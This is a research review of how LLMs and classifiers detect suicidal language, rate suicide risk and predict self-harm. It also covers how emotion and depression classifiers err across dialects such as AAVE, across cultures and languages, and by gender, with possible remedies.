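Studies of suicidal distress often use the word "detection" for three different tasks: deciding whether a text mentions suicide or despair, estimating whether a clinician would judge the writer to be at risk, and predicting whether the writer will later come to harm. Someone who writes that it is two years since their last suicide attempt clearly mentions suicide. A clinician would probably take the earlier attempt seriously without treating the message as an emergency. The message gives very little idea of whether the person will attempt suicide again. A high score for recognising mentions of suicide is therefore poor evidence that a system can predict harm.

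### Finding suicidal language

The most realistic test of recognising mentions of suicide used what teenagers typed on their own phones, including private messages and web searches. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, had staff label 171,468 entries from 22 teenagers at elevated risk of suicide. Only 749 entries (0.44%) were related to suicide. A word list the researchers built for teenage slang found 86% of these, and 57% of the entries it flagged were correct (its precision). GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, also found 86% when the prompt included a few labelled examples, but its precision was 36%. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the unrelated entries, but there were so many of them that its false alarms outnumbered its correct ones.

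The researchers then ran the word list on every entry from a group of 140 teenagers, and staff read all 8,247 entries that it flagged. The staff judged 53% to be about suicide. Of those, an estimated 14.5% expressed the writer's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and were not jokes or exaggeration. That is roughly one in thirteen of all the flagged entries. GPT-4o mini identified these entries with 65% recall and 34% precision. A current model would probably do better, but it would still lack context, because the phones recorded what the teenagers typed and not what other people wrote to them.

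### Clinicians' ratings of Reddit users

Researchers usually judge whether a writer is at risk by asking clinicians to read the text. *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known collection of such ratings. Four experts in assessing suicide risk read posts by 245 users of SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people who have suicidal thoughts or are worried about someone else. They rated each user's risk as none, low, moderate or severe, where severe meant a high risk of an attempt in the near future.

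The experts agreed well, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81. The two who had detailed instructions about what to look for, such as hopelessness, access to lethal means and previous attempts, reached 0.84. The two who relied on their training and a short description of the risk levels reached 0.77. Crowd workers reached only 0.55, even with the detailed instructions, and tended to overestimate the risk. They gave a severe rating to 34 of the 44 users whom the experts rated severe, but also to 62 others.

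These ratings became the ground truth for a contest at CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019) asked teams to predict users' risk levels from their SuicideWatch posts and, in a separate task, to screen users based on their posts elsewhere. For a later task at the workshop, Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues (2024) gave teams each user's risk level and asked them to use openly available LLMs to find the passages that supported it.

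Developers of assistants should be careful with these labels. Nobody followed up the Reddit users, so the experts could have agreed with each other and still been wrong. The instructions also told raters never to lower a rating, so the label records the worst moment in a series of posts rather than the user's current state, which is what an assistant has to assess. If someone wrote that they were going to kill themselves and later wrote that they had decided against it, the rating stayed severe.

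### LLMs compared with clinicians

Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested whether automated systems can judge how serious a post is. One psychiatrist sorted 516 SuicideWatch posts into four levels:

- Indicator: the post mentions suicide without any clear sign that the writer is at risk.
- Ideation: the writer expresses hopelessness or a wish not to exist, with no specific plan.
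- Behavior: the writer is actively considering suicide and, for example, mentions a method or access to means.
- Attempt: the writer describes an attempt or is in immediate danger.

Each level calls for a different response, from making resources available to contacting emergency services. Two other psychiatrists rated 20 of the posts and never differed from the first by more than one level. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was between 0.94 and 0.96. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only 20 posts, and the first psychiatrist alone labelled the other 496.

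OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores texts for self-harm content, separated the upper two risk levels from the lower two with an F1 of 0.86. That is only modestly above the 0.79 that calling every post high-risk would have scored, because about 65% of the posts belonged to the upper levels. When the tool had to choose among all four levels, its average F1 was 0.395, and it put too many posts in the most serious level. LLMs did better when the prompt defined each level in clinical terms and explained distinctions such as that between passive and active suicidal thoughts. The best average F1 was 0.562, without further training.

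Some of that gain may come from matching one psychiatrist's way of reading, since he both wrote the prompt and labelled the posts, although he wrote the prompt first. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their scores on the Reddit posts but raised them on short statements written by clinicians.

Conversations were harder still. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts from 100 female users of krisenchat, a German crisis chat service for people up to age 25. The sample included 25 users at each of four risk levels. Four psychologically trained counsellors from the service's suicide prevention unit had set these levels by answering 16 yes-or-no questions about each user, covering topics such as hopelessness, suicide plans and previous attempts.

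Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, answered the same 16 questions. One version of the prompt contained only the question, and another added examples of a "yes" and a "no". The table gives results at the model's most predictable setting.

| Risk level | Agreement among the counsellors (alpha) | Question only: recall / specificity | With examples: recall / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 93% / 49% | 50% / 92% |
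| Moderate | 0.67 | 25% / 63% | 42% / 67% |
| High | 0.63 | 5% / 93% | 48% / 70% |
| Very high | 0.76 | 6% / 100% | 31% / 92% |

When given only the question, the model rated as low-risk about half of the users who were above the lowest risk level. Adding examples helped a lot, but the model still misrated 69% of the very-high-risk users. A third version, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, did no better than the one with examples. In one case, the model's output stated that a patient had confirmed a suicide plan, but concluded that the patient had not explicitly expressed suicidal thoughts.

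These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger, because a very-high-risk user whom the model rated "high" counts as a miss. The system also gave the model only the five most relevant excerpts of a transcript for each question. The very-high-risk users had typically written several hundred messages, so some of the evidence may have been left out. Mixtral is also old now, but a newer model can't fix the counsellors' weak agreement on moderate and high risk, because no system can match all of them when they disagree about the level after reading the whole conversation.

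*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, reports that chatbots' ratings matched experts' adequately at the extremes of risk, but here too they consistently failed to separate the levels in between. Mixtral's poor recall for very high risk suggests that chatbots can have trouble at the extremes as well.

Clinicians can agree almost perfectly when the texts are easy to classify. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), two clinicians sorted 1,800 messages into crisis and non-crisis with a kappa of 0.99. Language models had written the messages, and the non-crisis half covered topics such as billing, diet and appointments. A high score on this set therefore shows only that a system can tell a crisis from a routine message.

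Real conversations at a realistic base rate give a fairer test. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians review 600 random conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, without seeing any automated labels. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An LLM that screened the same conversations flagged all six and five others, for a specificity of 99.2% and a precision of 55%.

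This is a good result for a state present in 1% of conversations. But six cases are too few to estimate recall precisely, and it could be as low as 54%. Four of the paper's six authors work for the company behind Ash. The clinicians judged whether suicidal thoughts or self-harm were present, not how much danger the user was in, so the test is closer to the one on teenagers' phones than to the krisenchat one. People using a mental-health app presumably describe their feelings more openly than people asking an assistant to send an email.

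### Questionnaires, diagnoses and bad evenings

Questionnaires replace the clinician's reading with the writer's own answers to standard questions. The PHQ-9 asks how often a person has had nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, describes a 2024 study by Shin and colleagues that compared PHQ-9 scores with two weeks of diary entries from 91 people. After training on such entries, GPT-3.5 identified who scored 10 or more with 90% accuracy. Without that training, it identified 93% of the people who scored 10 or more, but it must also have wrongly flagged about 24% of the rest. In another study in the review, GPT-4 predicted 51 people's scores on a social anxiety questionnaire from interviews with them, with a correlation of 0.79.

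Both tasks were much easier than inferring distress from an ordinary request to an assistant, because the diary writers produced two weeks of personal text and the interviewers asked directly about social anxiety.

The links are much weaker in everyday typing. Bloom and colleagues found that, in two separate groups of teenagers, the odds of the word list flagging an entry were 1.33 and 1.35 times as high for those with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour as for those without one. The association with the severity of current suicidal thoughts, measured by a questionnaire, was even smaller, with the odds rising by 17% or 18% for each standard deviation of severity. When staff counted only genuine, current statements about the writer's own active suicidal thoughts or behaviour, the odds were 3.27 times as high for teenagers with a history. Removing irrelevant flags therefore makes the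 rest more informative, but the results still describe differences between groups of people.

Medical diagnoses are harder to obtain, so researchers have often relied on what people announce. Shing and colleagues describe an approach in which researchers search for public statements such as "I have been diagnosed with depression" and someone then removes the jokes, such as a baseball fan's claim to have been diagnosed after a third straight defeat. Nobody can check whether the remaining statements are true or whether the comparison users are free of depression. As with the hashtag #drunk, the method also misses people who would never make such an announcement.

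Even a correct diagnosis or questionnaire score may not describe the user's present state. Someone who has been depressed for months may spend a pleasant evening planning a holiday, and someone with no history of depression may be in despair after a break-up. A system trained on depression scores could misjudge both, just as one that identifies heavy drinkers can misjudge who is drunk at the moment.

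*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) shows that people's answers can change within 30 days. The study followed 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety who were using Sona, a mental-health chatbot. At the start, 133 reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves in the previous two weeks. Of the 83 who answered the same question 30 days later, 45 (54%) reported none.

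Counsellors also tried to contact everyone whose questionnaire answers or conversation triggered an alert. They completed 71 follow-up assessments, of which 30 found no recent suicidal thoughts and no past attempt. Only one person reported having suicidal thoughts at the time of the assessment. The counsellors never reached 58% of the people they tried to contact, and some of those they did reach may have been unwilling to admit such thoughts to a stranger. Still, a positive answer about the past two weeks seldom identified someone who would report being in crisis when a counsellor called.

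### Predicting later harm

Most models that predict suicide or self-harm don't use people's messages. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. The predictions came mainly from health records, insurance claims and national registries. A few models used clinicians' notes, but none used conversations with a chatbot.

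In studies that followed a population over time, the models identified 45% of the people who later died by suicide and 46% of those who later needed hospital treatment for self-harm. Specificity was 95% for both outcomes, but precision was only 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. In studies that compared selected cases with selected controls, a design that tends to overstate accuracy, the models identified 82% of self-harm cases. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

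The effect of the base rate is easiest to see with the positive likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate:

$$LR_+ = \frac{\text{recall}}{1 - \text{specificity}}, \qquad \text{odds after an alarm} = \text{odds before} \times LR_+$$

The models in the review had likelihood ratios of roughly 6 to 10. The table shows the precision a ratio of 10 would give for different outcomes within a year.

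| Outcome and population | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

In the general population, 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false. An assistant deciding how to respond to a user needs to judge the risk over the next few hours rather than the next year, so the base rate would be even lower.

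Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate either to screen for people at risk or to decide who gets treatment. Whatever the statistics, an assistant should still respond to a user who says they intend to die tonight. A direct statement of intent is presumably much stronger evidence than a pattern in hospital records. For less direct language, though, the evidence is missing. Bloom and colleagues note that nobody knows which kinds of suicidal language, if any, predict harm in the short term.

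### Typical errors

Idioms such as "This homework is killing me" cause the most obvious false alarms. Teenagers also use "kms", short for "kill myself", in the same way, and GPT-4o mini had trouble separating "missed the bus kms" from "thinking about kms". (Bloom and colleagues altered or paraphrased their examples to protect the writers.) Jokes and exaggeration made up about 20% of the suicide-related entries. Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour made such jokes about as often as the others did, so the jokes didn't help tell the two groups apart, though an individual joke may still come from someone who is struggling.

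Fiction and entertainment produce false alarms too. The phone entries included "when romeo kills himself", "lets play suicide mission" and a question about whether someone had seen a television series about suicide. Song lyrics written by the user are harder to interpret, because a bleak verse may be a writing exercise or the only way the user feels able to raise the subject.

Some users are worried about someone else. A teenager who asks for help because a friend may hurt themselves needs advice about the friend, not a response that treats the teenager as suicidal. But teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour sent supportive messages to others in that situation more often than other teenagers did (odds ratio about 3). An assistant could reasonably help with the friend first and then ask how the user is coping.

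Past crises are another common source of error, as in the message about an attempt two years ago. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) includes time in its labels, so a system has to separate past crises from ongoing ones. Clinicians labelled the 600 test examples, which also cover domestic violence, child abuse and other dangers.

Misses often involve language that only some people understand. Teenagers write "sewerslide" to get past filters, and word lists have to be updated for each new spelling. One Ash user had a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the app's separate safety classifier did not trigger, but the chatbot offered crisis resources. It recognised the meaning only because the user had explained the code.

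People in danger may also write nothing alarming. Among the Sona users, conversations triggered only 50 alerts in 30 days, so at least 83 of the 133 people who had reported suicidal or self-harm thoughts at the start never triggered one. Clinicians reviewed the available conversations and found no further cases of ongoing active suicidal thoughts that should have raised an alert. Most of these people apparently hadn't mentioned the subject. The one person who told a counsellor about current suicidal thoughts had come to the team's attention through the questionnaire, not through their messages to the chatbot.

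The wording of the resignation message may reveal little about how distressed the user is. Bloom and colleagues' coding guide gives "I'm so done with life" as an example of giving up on life, but the user wrote "im so done wiht this place", probably meaning the office. Suicide-related entries were also most common between midnight and 6 a.m., when this message was sent, but they were rare even then.

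### Implicit signs and longer conversations

Longer conversations usually provide more evidence. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested models on Chinese group chats, showing them between 30% and 100% of each one. The models could recognise irrelevant chats from the first 30%. They recognised suicide attempts, the most serious category, poorly until they had seen most of the chat, because the evidence often came late or was scattered across several messages. A system that judged only the opening messages would therefore miss many suicide attempts.

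*SAFE-Teen* (2026), however, cites earlier research suggesting that models may become less accurate at detecting suicidal thoughts as a conversation gets longer. The two findings are compatible, since a long conversation may contain both the decisive message and a lot of distracting material. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) points out that many tests avoid this issue by using a single message with an obvious warning sign.

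Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's alert system, which uses Claude Opus 4.7, on complete dialogues that four clinical experts had labelled. It flagged all 58 dialogues with ongoing active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of 309 that contained no sign of a crisis. The comparison left out ambiguous dialogues, which would have been the hardest. In normal use, the system reads a conversation only after it has ended, too late to change the chatbot's replies.

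Details unrelated to the danger can affect whether a system reacts. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* presented OpenAI's health assistant with written cases, including one about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose. A banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when that case contained no medical findings, but in none of the 16 when it included normal findings. Of 14 versions of several such cases, only four versions produced the banner. It appeared less reliably when the person had identified a method, although that is a sign of greater danger.

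Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, tested eight LLMs on texts that hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them, and report that the models had significant difficulty. An LLM wrote the 1,308 texts. It replaced direct references to death with images, such as staring at a blank screen, and added a setting, such as a factory closure. Two people then had to agree that each text still contained suicidal thoughts.

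No suicidal person wrote any of the texts, which weakens this test. A real worker who stares at a screen after losing a job may be suicidal, or may be wondering how to pay the rent. The collection also contains no harmless texts for comparison, so a model could do well at recognition by treating every gloomy message as suicidal. GPT-4 graded the models on whether their replies were suitable, so a model that recognised the danger could still score badly for answering with generic reassurance.

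## Errors that differ by dialect, culture and group

A classifier's average score can hide large differences in how well it works for different people. The kind of error can also differ, with a system mistaking some people's jokes for anger and missing other people's depression.

### False anger in African American Vernacular English

African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a rule-governed variety of English used in many African American communities. Its features include "be" for habitual actions ("I be out every Friday") and leaving out "is" or "are" ("She a nurse"). In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), Dorn, Chance and colleagues compared how emotion classifiers handle AAVE and General American English (GAE), which is American English without marked regional or ethnic features.

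The study started with 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. A program checked each tweet for features of African American Vernacular English, scaled each feature's result from 0 to 1, and averaged them to get the tweet's dialect density. This score tended to be higher in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (correlation 0.68), but it can't identify who wrote a tweet.

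Dorn and colleagues then drew a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them with an AAVE density of at least 0.07. Twelve people rated each of seven emotions in the tweets as absent, slight or strong. Three of the twelve were African American speakers of AAVE, and only their ratings counted for the AAVE-dense tweets. All twelve people's ratings counted for the rest, which are the GAE tweets in the comparison.

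| System | False positive rate for anger, all tweets | Rate on AAVE divided by rate on GAE |
|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo, a classifier built on BERT | 37% | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa trained on GoEmotions | 15% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 2.8 |
| Latimer, a GPT model fine-tuned on more diverse texts | 11% | 2.6 |

SpanEmo wrongly labelled as angry 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English (GAE) and 60% of those in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). GPT-4o-mini made this error far less often, at roughly 7% and 21% (estimated from its average rate and the ratio between dialects), but that ratio was larger than SpanEmo's. It also missed joy four times as often in AAVE tweets as in GAE ones, although it missed only about 9% of joyful tweets overall. SpanEmo missed sadness about three times as often in AAVE tweets.

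A system that misreads banter as an insult can mistake joy for anger. Dorn and colleagues cite earlier research on the phrase "You're a fool", which White audiences may take as an insult but which often signals banter in African American communities. Suppose a user types it after an assistant makes a bad pun. A reader who knows the usage sees that the user enjoyed the joke, but a system that treats "fool" as hostile records anger and no joy. The assistant may then apologise for something the user liked.

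### Swearing and other possible causes

Dorn and colleagues used regressions to estimate how strongly each dialect feature predicted each reader's and each model's labels. Among outside readers, the strongest predictor was the n-word, with an average coefficient of 0.29 compared with 0.17 for in-group readers. For the models, it was compounds ending in "-ass", as in "some random-ass bar" (0.24 compared with 0.17). For in-group readers, it was "done" marking a completed action, as in "she done left already".

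This suggests that models and outside readers rely more on words that count as profanity in GAE, even when an AAVE speaker uses them neutrally or affectionately. Some training data may make this worse. Muhammad and colleagues removed texts with excessive expletives from BRIGHTER, so a classifier trained on it learns from fewer examples of friendly swearing.

Swearing probably explains only part of the gap. All the features together accounted for only 17% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's anger labels, slightly less than the 20% for in-group readers, yet GPT-4o-mini had the widest relative gap. The dialect score counts two kinds of profanity, so the researchers partly selected the AAVE-dense tweets for profanity. They didn't compare these tweets with GAE tweets containing as much swearing. Some of the gap may therefore come from a general difficulty interpreting swearing, which a developer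 could fix without modelling dialect.

The AAVE-dense tweets also seem to have contained more real anger. The published precision, recall and false positive rates imply that in-group readers labelled nearly half of them angry, compared with about one in eight of the others. Part of that difference comes from the readers, because the in-group readers marked more of almost every emotion in both kinds of tweet. The false positive rates already allow for the difference, since they cover only tweets labelled not angry. But the difference weakens another of the paper's results, that models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (median correlation 0.27). Most of those tweets had no labels, so some of the predictions may have been right.

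Only one in-group reader labelled each of 24% of the AAVE-dense tweets, and two labelled each of the rest, while the other tweets had 3.4 readers on average. With so few readers, one person's mistake can make a correct guess look like a false alarm. The in-group readers agreed well about anger, however, with a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.50 among outside readers.

SpanEmo's rates are high partly because the researchers counted an emotion as present whenever its score reached 0.05. A stricter threshold would lower both the 25% and the 60%, and might change the ratio between them. The low threshold can't account for the whole finding, because the gap also appeared with GPT-4o-mini, which named emotions directly.

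The tweets are more than a decade old, and newer LLMs have replaced the ones in the study. Nobody seems to have repeated the study on 2026 models, so the size of the gap in current assistants is unknown.

### Depression that goes unnoticed

The main worry with depression is that systems will miss it. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied 868 US Facebook users, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender. Participants shared their status updates and completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire.

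Earlier research found that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often. In a later study, this held for White participants but not for Black participants, who used these words more overall but no more often when they were more depressed. Language about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging was also associated with depression only among White participants.

The researchers then trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with PHQ-9 scores.

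| Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.204 | 0.126 |

Squaring the correlations shows that the first model accounted for about 15% of the variation in severity among White participants and less than 2% among Black participants. With 434 people in each group, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

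A model this weak gives a severely depressed Black user much the same score as a Black user who isn't depressed. An assistant that relied on it would often fail to offer help, whereas an assistant that wrongly detects anger reacts to something that isn't there. The same person could have a joke flagged as hostile one day and their distress overlooked the next.

The study reports correlations, though, and not how many depressed people a system would miss. A model that treats "I" as a sign of depression could also raise false alarms about Black users who are well, because Black participants used "I" more in general. Knowing a person's identity can also lead a system to overreact. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) cites research in which LLMs were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments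 for Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients.

Two published replies questioned how widely Rai and colleagues' results apply. In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) pointed out that Facebook posts are public, and that people who expect prejudice may express distress only in private. If so, messages to a chatbot could reveal more than status updates do. De Freitas also expected newer models to do better because they were trained on far more text, probably including more by Black writers.

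Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, objected that the paper omitted details such as test-set sizes, and that its language-model version used BERT without retraining it for the task. Wang also found it odd that the model trained on Black participants' posts did better on White participants. But the gap between 0.204 and 0.126 is small enough to be chance. It could also arise if the model had learned some general signs of depression that White participants showed more clearly.

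Rai gave Penn Today two possible explanations for the weak predictions: models may need more data to learn the patterns in Black people's language, or Black people may not show signs of depression on social media. The study's results are consistent with both.

Some evidence comes from more private speech. Junias and colleagues used transcripts of clinical interviews, with a short depression questionnaire as ground truth. Mental-RoBERTa, an older model adapted to mental-health text, detected depression in a smaller share of depressed African American participants than of depressed White participants, with a gap of 25 percentage points. The gap between Hispanic and White participants was 71 points. GPT-4o-mini did better overall, especially for Hispanic participants, but racial differences remained. Only nine African American and three Hispanic participants had depression, so one person could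 shift the African American score by 11 points or the Hispanic score by 33.

"I" is an unreliable marker of depression in other languages as well. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between first-person singular pronouns and depression severity in Korean, where speakers often leave pronouns out. However, all the patients had bipolar disorder, which may have hidden a link. *Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder* (Trifu, Nemeș and colleagues, 2024) studied 62 Romanian patients and 43 people without depression. According to the editorial *Depression across cultures and linguistic identities*, the patients used "we" forms more often than "I" forms. A classifier that had learned the English pattern might miss depression in these patients.

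### Scores in different languages

Muhammad and colleagues ran the SemEval-2025 emotion contest in more than 30 languages, and the best scores varied widely by language. The table compares some of them with those of the best of the five LLMs that BRIGHTER tested with eight labelled examples in the prompt. All figures are F1 scores averaged over the emotions.

| Language | Best contest entry | Best prompted LLM | Readers per text |
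|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.926 | 0.797 | 4 to 5 |
| English | 0.823 | 0.656 | 5 to 30 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.674 | 0.487 | 3 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 0.548 | 0.404 | 3 |
| Yoruba | 0.461 | 0.274 | 3 |
| Swahili | 0.386 | 0.333 | 3 |
| Emakhuwa (Mozambique) | 0.325 | 0.204 | 3 |

These scores can't be used to rank how well the systems understand each language, because the texts also differ. The Hindi score is high partly because annotators made up emotional sentences on set topics, and about 80% of the test sentences had a single label. The Yoruba texts came from the news, which often reports upsetting events without showing how the writer feels.

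Emakhuwa and Mozambican Portuguese allow a fairer comparison because the Emakhuwa texts are checked translations of the Portuguese ones. The best contest score still fell from 0.548 in Portuguese to 0.325 in Emakhuwa, and the best LLM's score halved. Translation may have made some emotions less clear, but much of the drop probably occurred because the models had seen little Emakhuwa in training.

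The LLMs also usually did better with English instructions than with instructions in the language of the text, especially for languages with few resources, such as Hausa and Emakhuwa. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models judged the same content differently in English and Chinese, including when they rated the severity of depression.

Model performance also varies between varieties of English. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes the BESSTIE benchmark, where models trained on "inner-circle" English, such as Australian or British, did worse on "outer-circle" English, such as Indian, with the largest drop for sarcasm. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024) reports uneven performance on the simpler task of telling positive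 reviews from negative ones.

### The same event in different countries

A system can interpret every word correctly and still misjudge how someone feels about an event. *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 questions of the form "How would you feel when...?", written without emotion words. At least five people in each of six countries answered each question by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the majority answer became that country's label.

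One question was about a person who joins a meeting ten minutes after it has started. The majority answer was anger in the United States, Germany, India and Mexico, and neutral in the United Arab Emirates and Ethiopia. Suppose a user writes to an assistant, "Karim joined ten minutes after we started. Send him the notes." If the user works in Chicago, some irritation is plausible, and the assistant might reasonably suggest a tactful line to send with the notes. If the user works in Addis Ababa, the first sentence may simply explain why Karim needs them.

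GPT-4 got this question wrong for three of the six countries, even though the prompt stated where the person lived. It predicted anger for the Emirates and Ethiopia, but neutral for the United States. The error for the United States suggests that the model wasn't simply applying American norms everywhere.

The German results show a more general tendency for models to see too much emotion. The majority answer among German participants was "neutral" for 87% of the questions, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 87%. The best of 11 models scored 72%, and GPT-4 scored about 50%. Some of the German answers may have come from crowd workers who clicked "neutral" to save time. But if the answers are roughly right, an assistant with GPT-4's tendencies would attribute feelings to many German users who have none about the situation they describe.

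The idea that models assume Western norms comes partly from *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023), which examined how models position 271 emotions relative to one another. The arrangements in separate English and Japanese models were almost uncorrelated (0.055). In one multilingual model, the correlation between the English and Japanese arrangements was 0.485, which suggests that training on many languages together had made the Japanese arrangement more like the English one.

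The researchers also asked GPT-4 how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When the prompt was in English and said "You live in Japan", GPT-4 described feeling nervous. When the prompt was in Japanese, it described a fun and exciting experience, which their annotators judged culturally inappropriate. But the Japanese verb in the prompt can also mean facing someone in a contest, so the translation may partly explain this answer.

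In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six LLMs to answer a survey as European Americans or Latin Americans and compared the results with 598 people's answers. The real European Americans expressed emotions that assert the self, such as pride and anger, more strongly than emotions that bind people together, such as friendliness and guilt. Although LLMs supposedly assume European American norms, all six reversed this pattern when answering as European Americans, perhaps because training had made them unusually agreeable. The study tested how models express emotion in a role, so it is only indirect evidence about how they interpret users.

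Replying in the user's language doesn't solve the problem. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) found that using the matching language doesn't ensure that emotion is read in a culturally suitable way, and can make the reading worse. Language is also a poor guide to culture, since a Spanish speaker might live in Mexico City, Madrid or Miami.

### Gender, disability and English as a second language

*Angry Men, Sad Women: Large Language Models Reflect Gendered Stereotypes in Emotion Attribution*, a paper cited in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026), states the gender pattern most clearly in its title. An assistant that followed this stereotype and guessed a user's gender from a name or email signature might treat a despairing man as angry and try to comfort a woman who wanted her complaint dealt with.

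Junias and colleagues found a similar pattern for depression. With one labelled example in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini identified 81% of the women with depression and 74% of the men. The gap for Mental-RoBERTa was 14 points. Only 23 women and 19 men had depression, so these differences are imprecise. Both systems worked from transcripts, so the gaps might reflect real differences in how men and women talk about low mood rather than stereotypes about gender.

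When people write in a second language, their directness can be mistaken for anger. "Send me the corrected file today" is a normal request in many languages, and a learner may not yet use the softer "would you mind" a fluent writer would add. BESSTIE provides related evidence, but it covers established varieties of English, whose speakers may have used English all their lives. It also tested sentiment and sarcasm, so it can't show how often a system mistakes a blunt request for an angry one.

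None of the studies by Dorn, Rai, Junias, Belay and their colleagues reported separate results for autistic or disabled writers, so their error rates may not hold for these groups. A crude detector may mistake the spelling errors of a user with dyslexia for signs of drinking, and a hand tremor could disturb the touch measurements in Mariakakis and colleagues' phone test. Some autistic people write more literally or directly than others expect, which a classifier might label as coldness or irritation. Because these traits persist, a system would repeatedly make the same mistake about the same user. Comparing a user's messages with their own earlier ones would probably help more than raising average accuracy.

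### Possible remedies

The best-supported way to improve testing is to have members of a group label that group's texts. In Dorn and colleagues' study, the models agreed more with outside readers than with in-group readers about joy, anger and disgust, so a test that used only outside readers' labels would have hidden some of the models' mistakes. In-group readers can still be wrong about a particular writer, and Li and colleagues found that sharing a writer's age group, gender and race improved readers' guesses only slightly.

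There is less evidence that training on a group's data improves the systems themselves. Rai and colleagues' model did no better on Black participants after training on Black participants' posts. Latimer, a model fine-tuned on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications, lowered the anger ratio only from GPT-4o-mini's 2.8 to 2.6 and the missed-joy ratio from 4.0 to 3.5. Its average F1 across the emotions was slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini's, at 0.56 compared with 0.59. However, Latimer was not fine-tuned on AAVE messages labeled for emotion, so a model trained on many of them might improve more.

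Dorn and colleagues also tried explaining the dialect in the prompt. AAVE-speaking authors wrote step-by-step explanations of the correct labels for tweets that co-authors who don't speak AAVE had misunderstood. Adding these explanations changed the models' average F1 by about one point at most, but it's unclear from that average whether the gap between dialects narrowed.

Another approach changes what training aims for. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group has little influence. Junias and colleagues instead trained Mental-RoBERTa to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst,

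$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{s} \text{CE}_s$$

where $\text{CE}_s$ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, for group $s$. This narrowed the gaps in recall by gender and by race, and gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than a second method that penalised differences between groups directly. The method needs enough people in every group, and three depressed Hispanic participants are far too few to show that it would work elsewhere.

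The researchers tried asking GPT-4o-mini to treat everyone equally and to judge only by language and behaviour. With one labelled example, the difference in recall between men and women was no longer statistically significant, but in such a small sample this is weak evidence that the gap had closed. Neither the instruction nor extra examples effectively reduced the racial differences.

Telling the model where the user lives is easy but seems to help only a little. Belay and colleagues recommend it, and report that it raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21 points with Hindi prompts, but their own tables show 41% without the country and 40% with it. With English prompts, GPT-4 gained between zero and six points in the tables. More detailed cultural information may work better. In *ArtECulture* (2026), a test of emotional responses to artworks, supplying cultural knowledge improved every model, and further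 training on the task improved them much more. It is unclear whether this carries over to messages.

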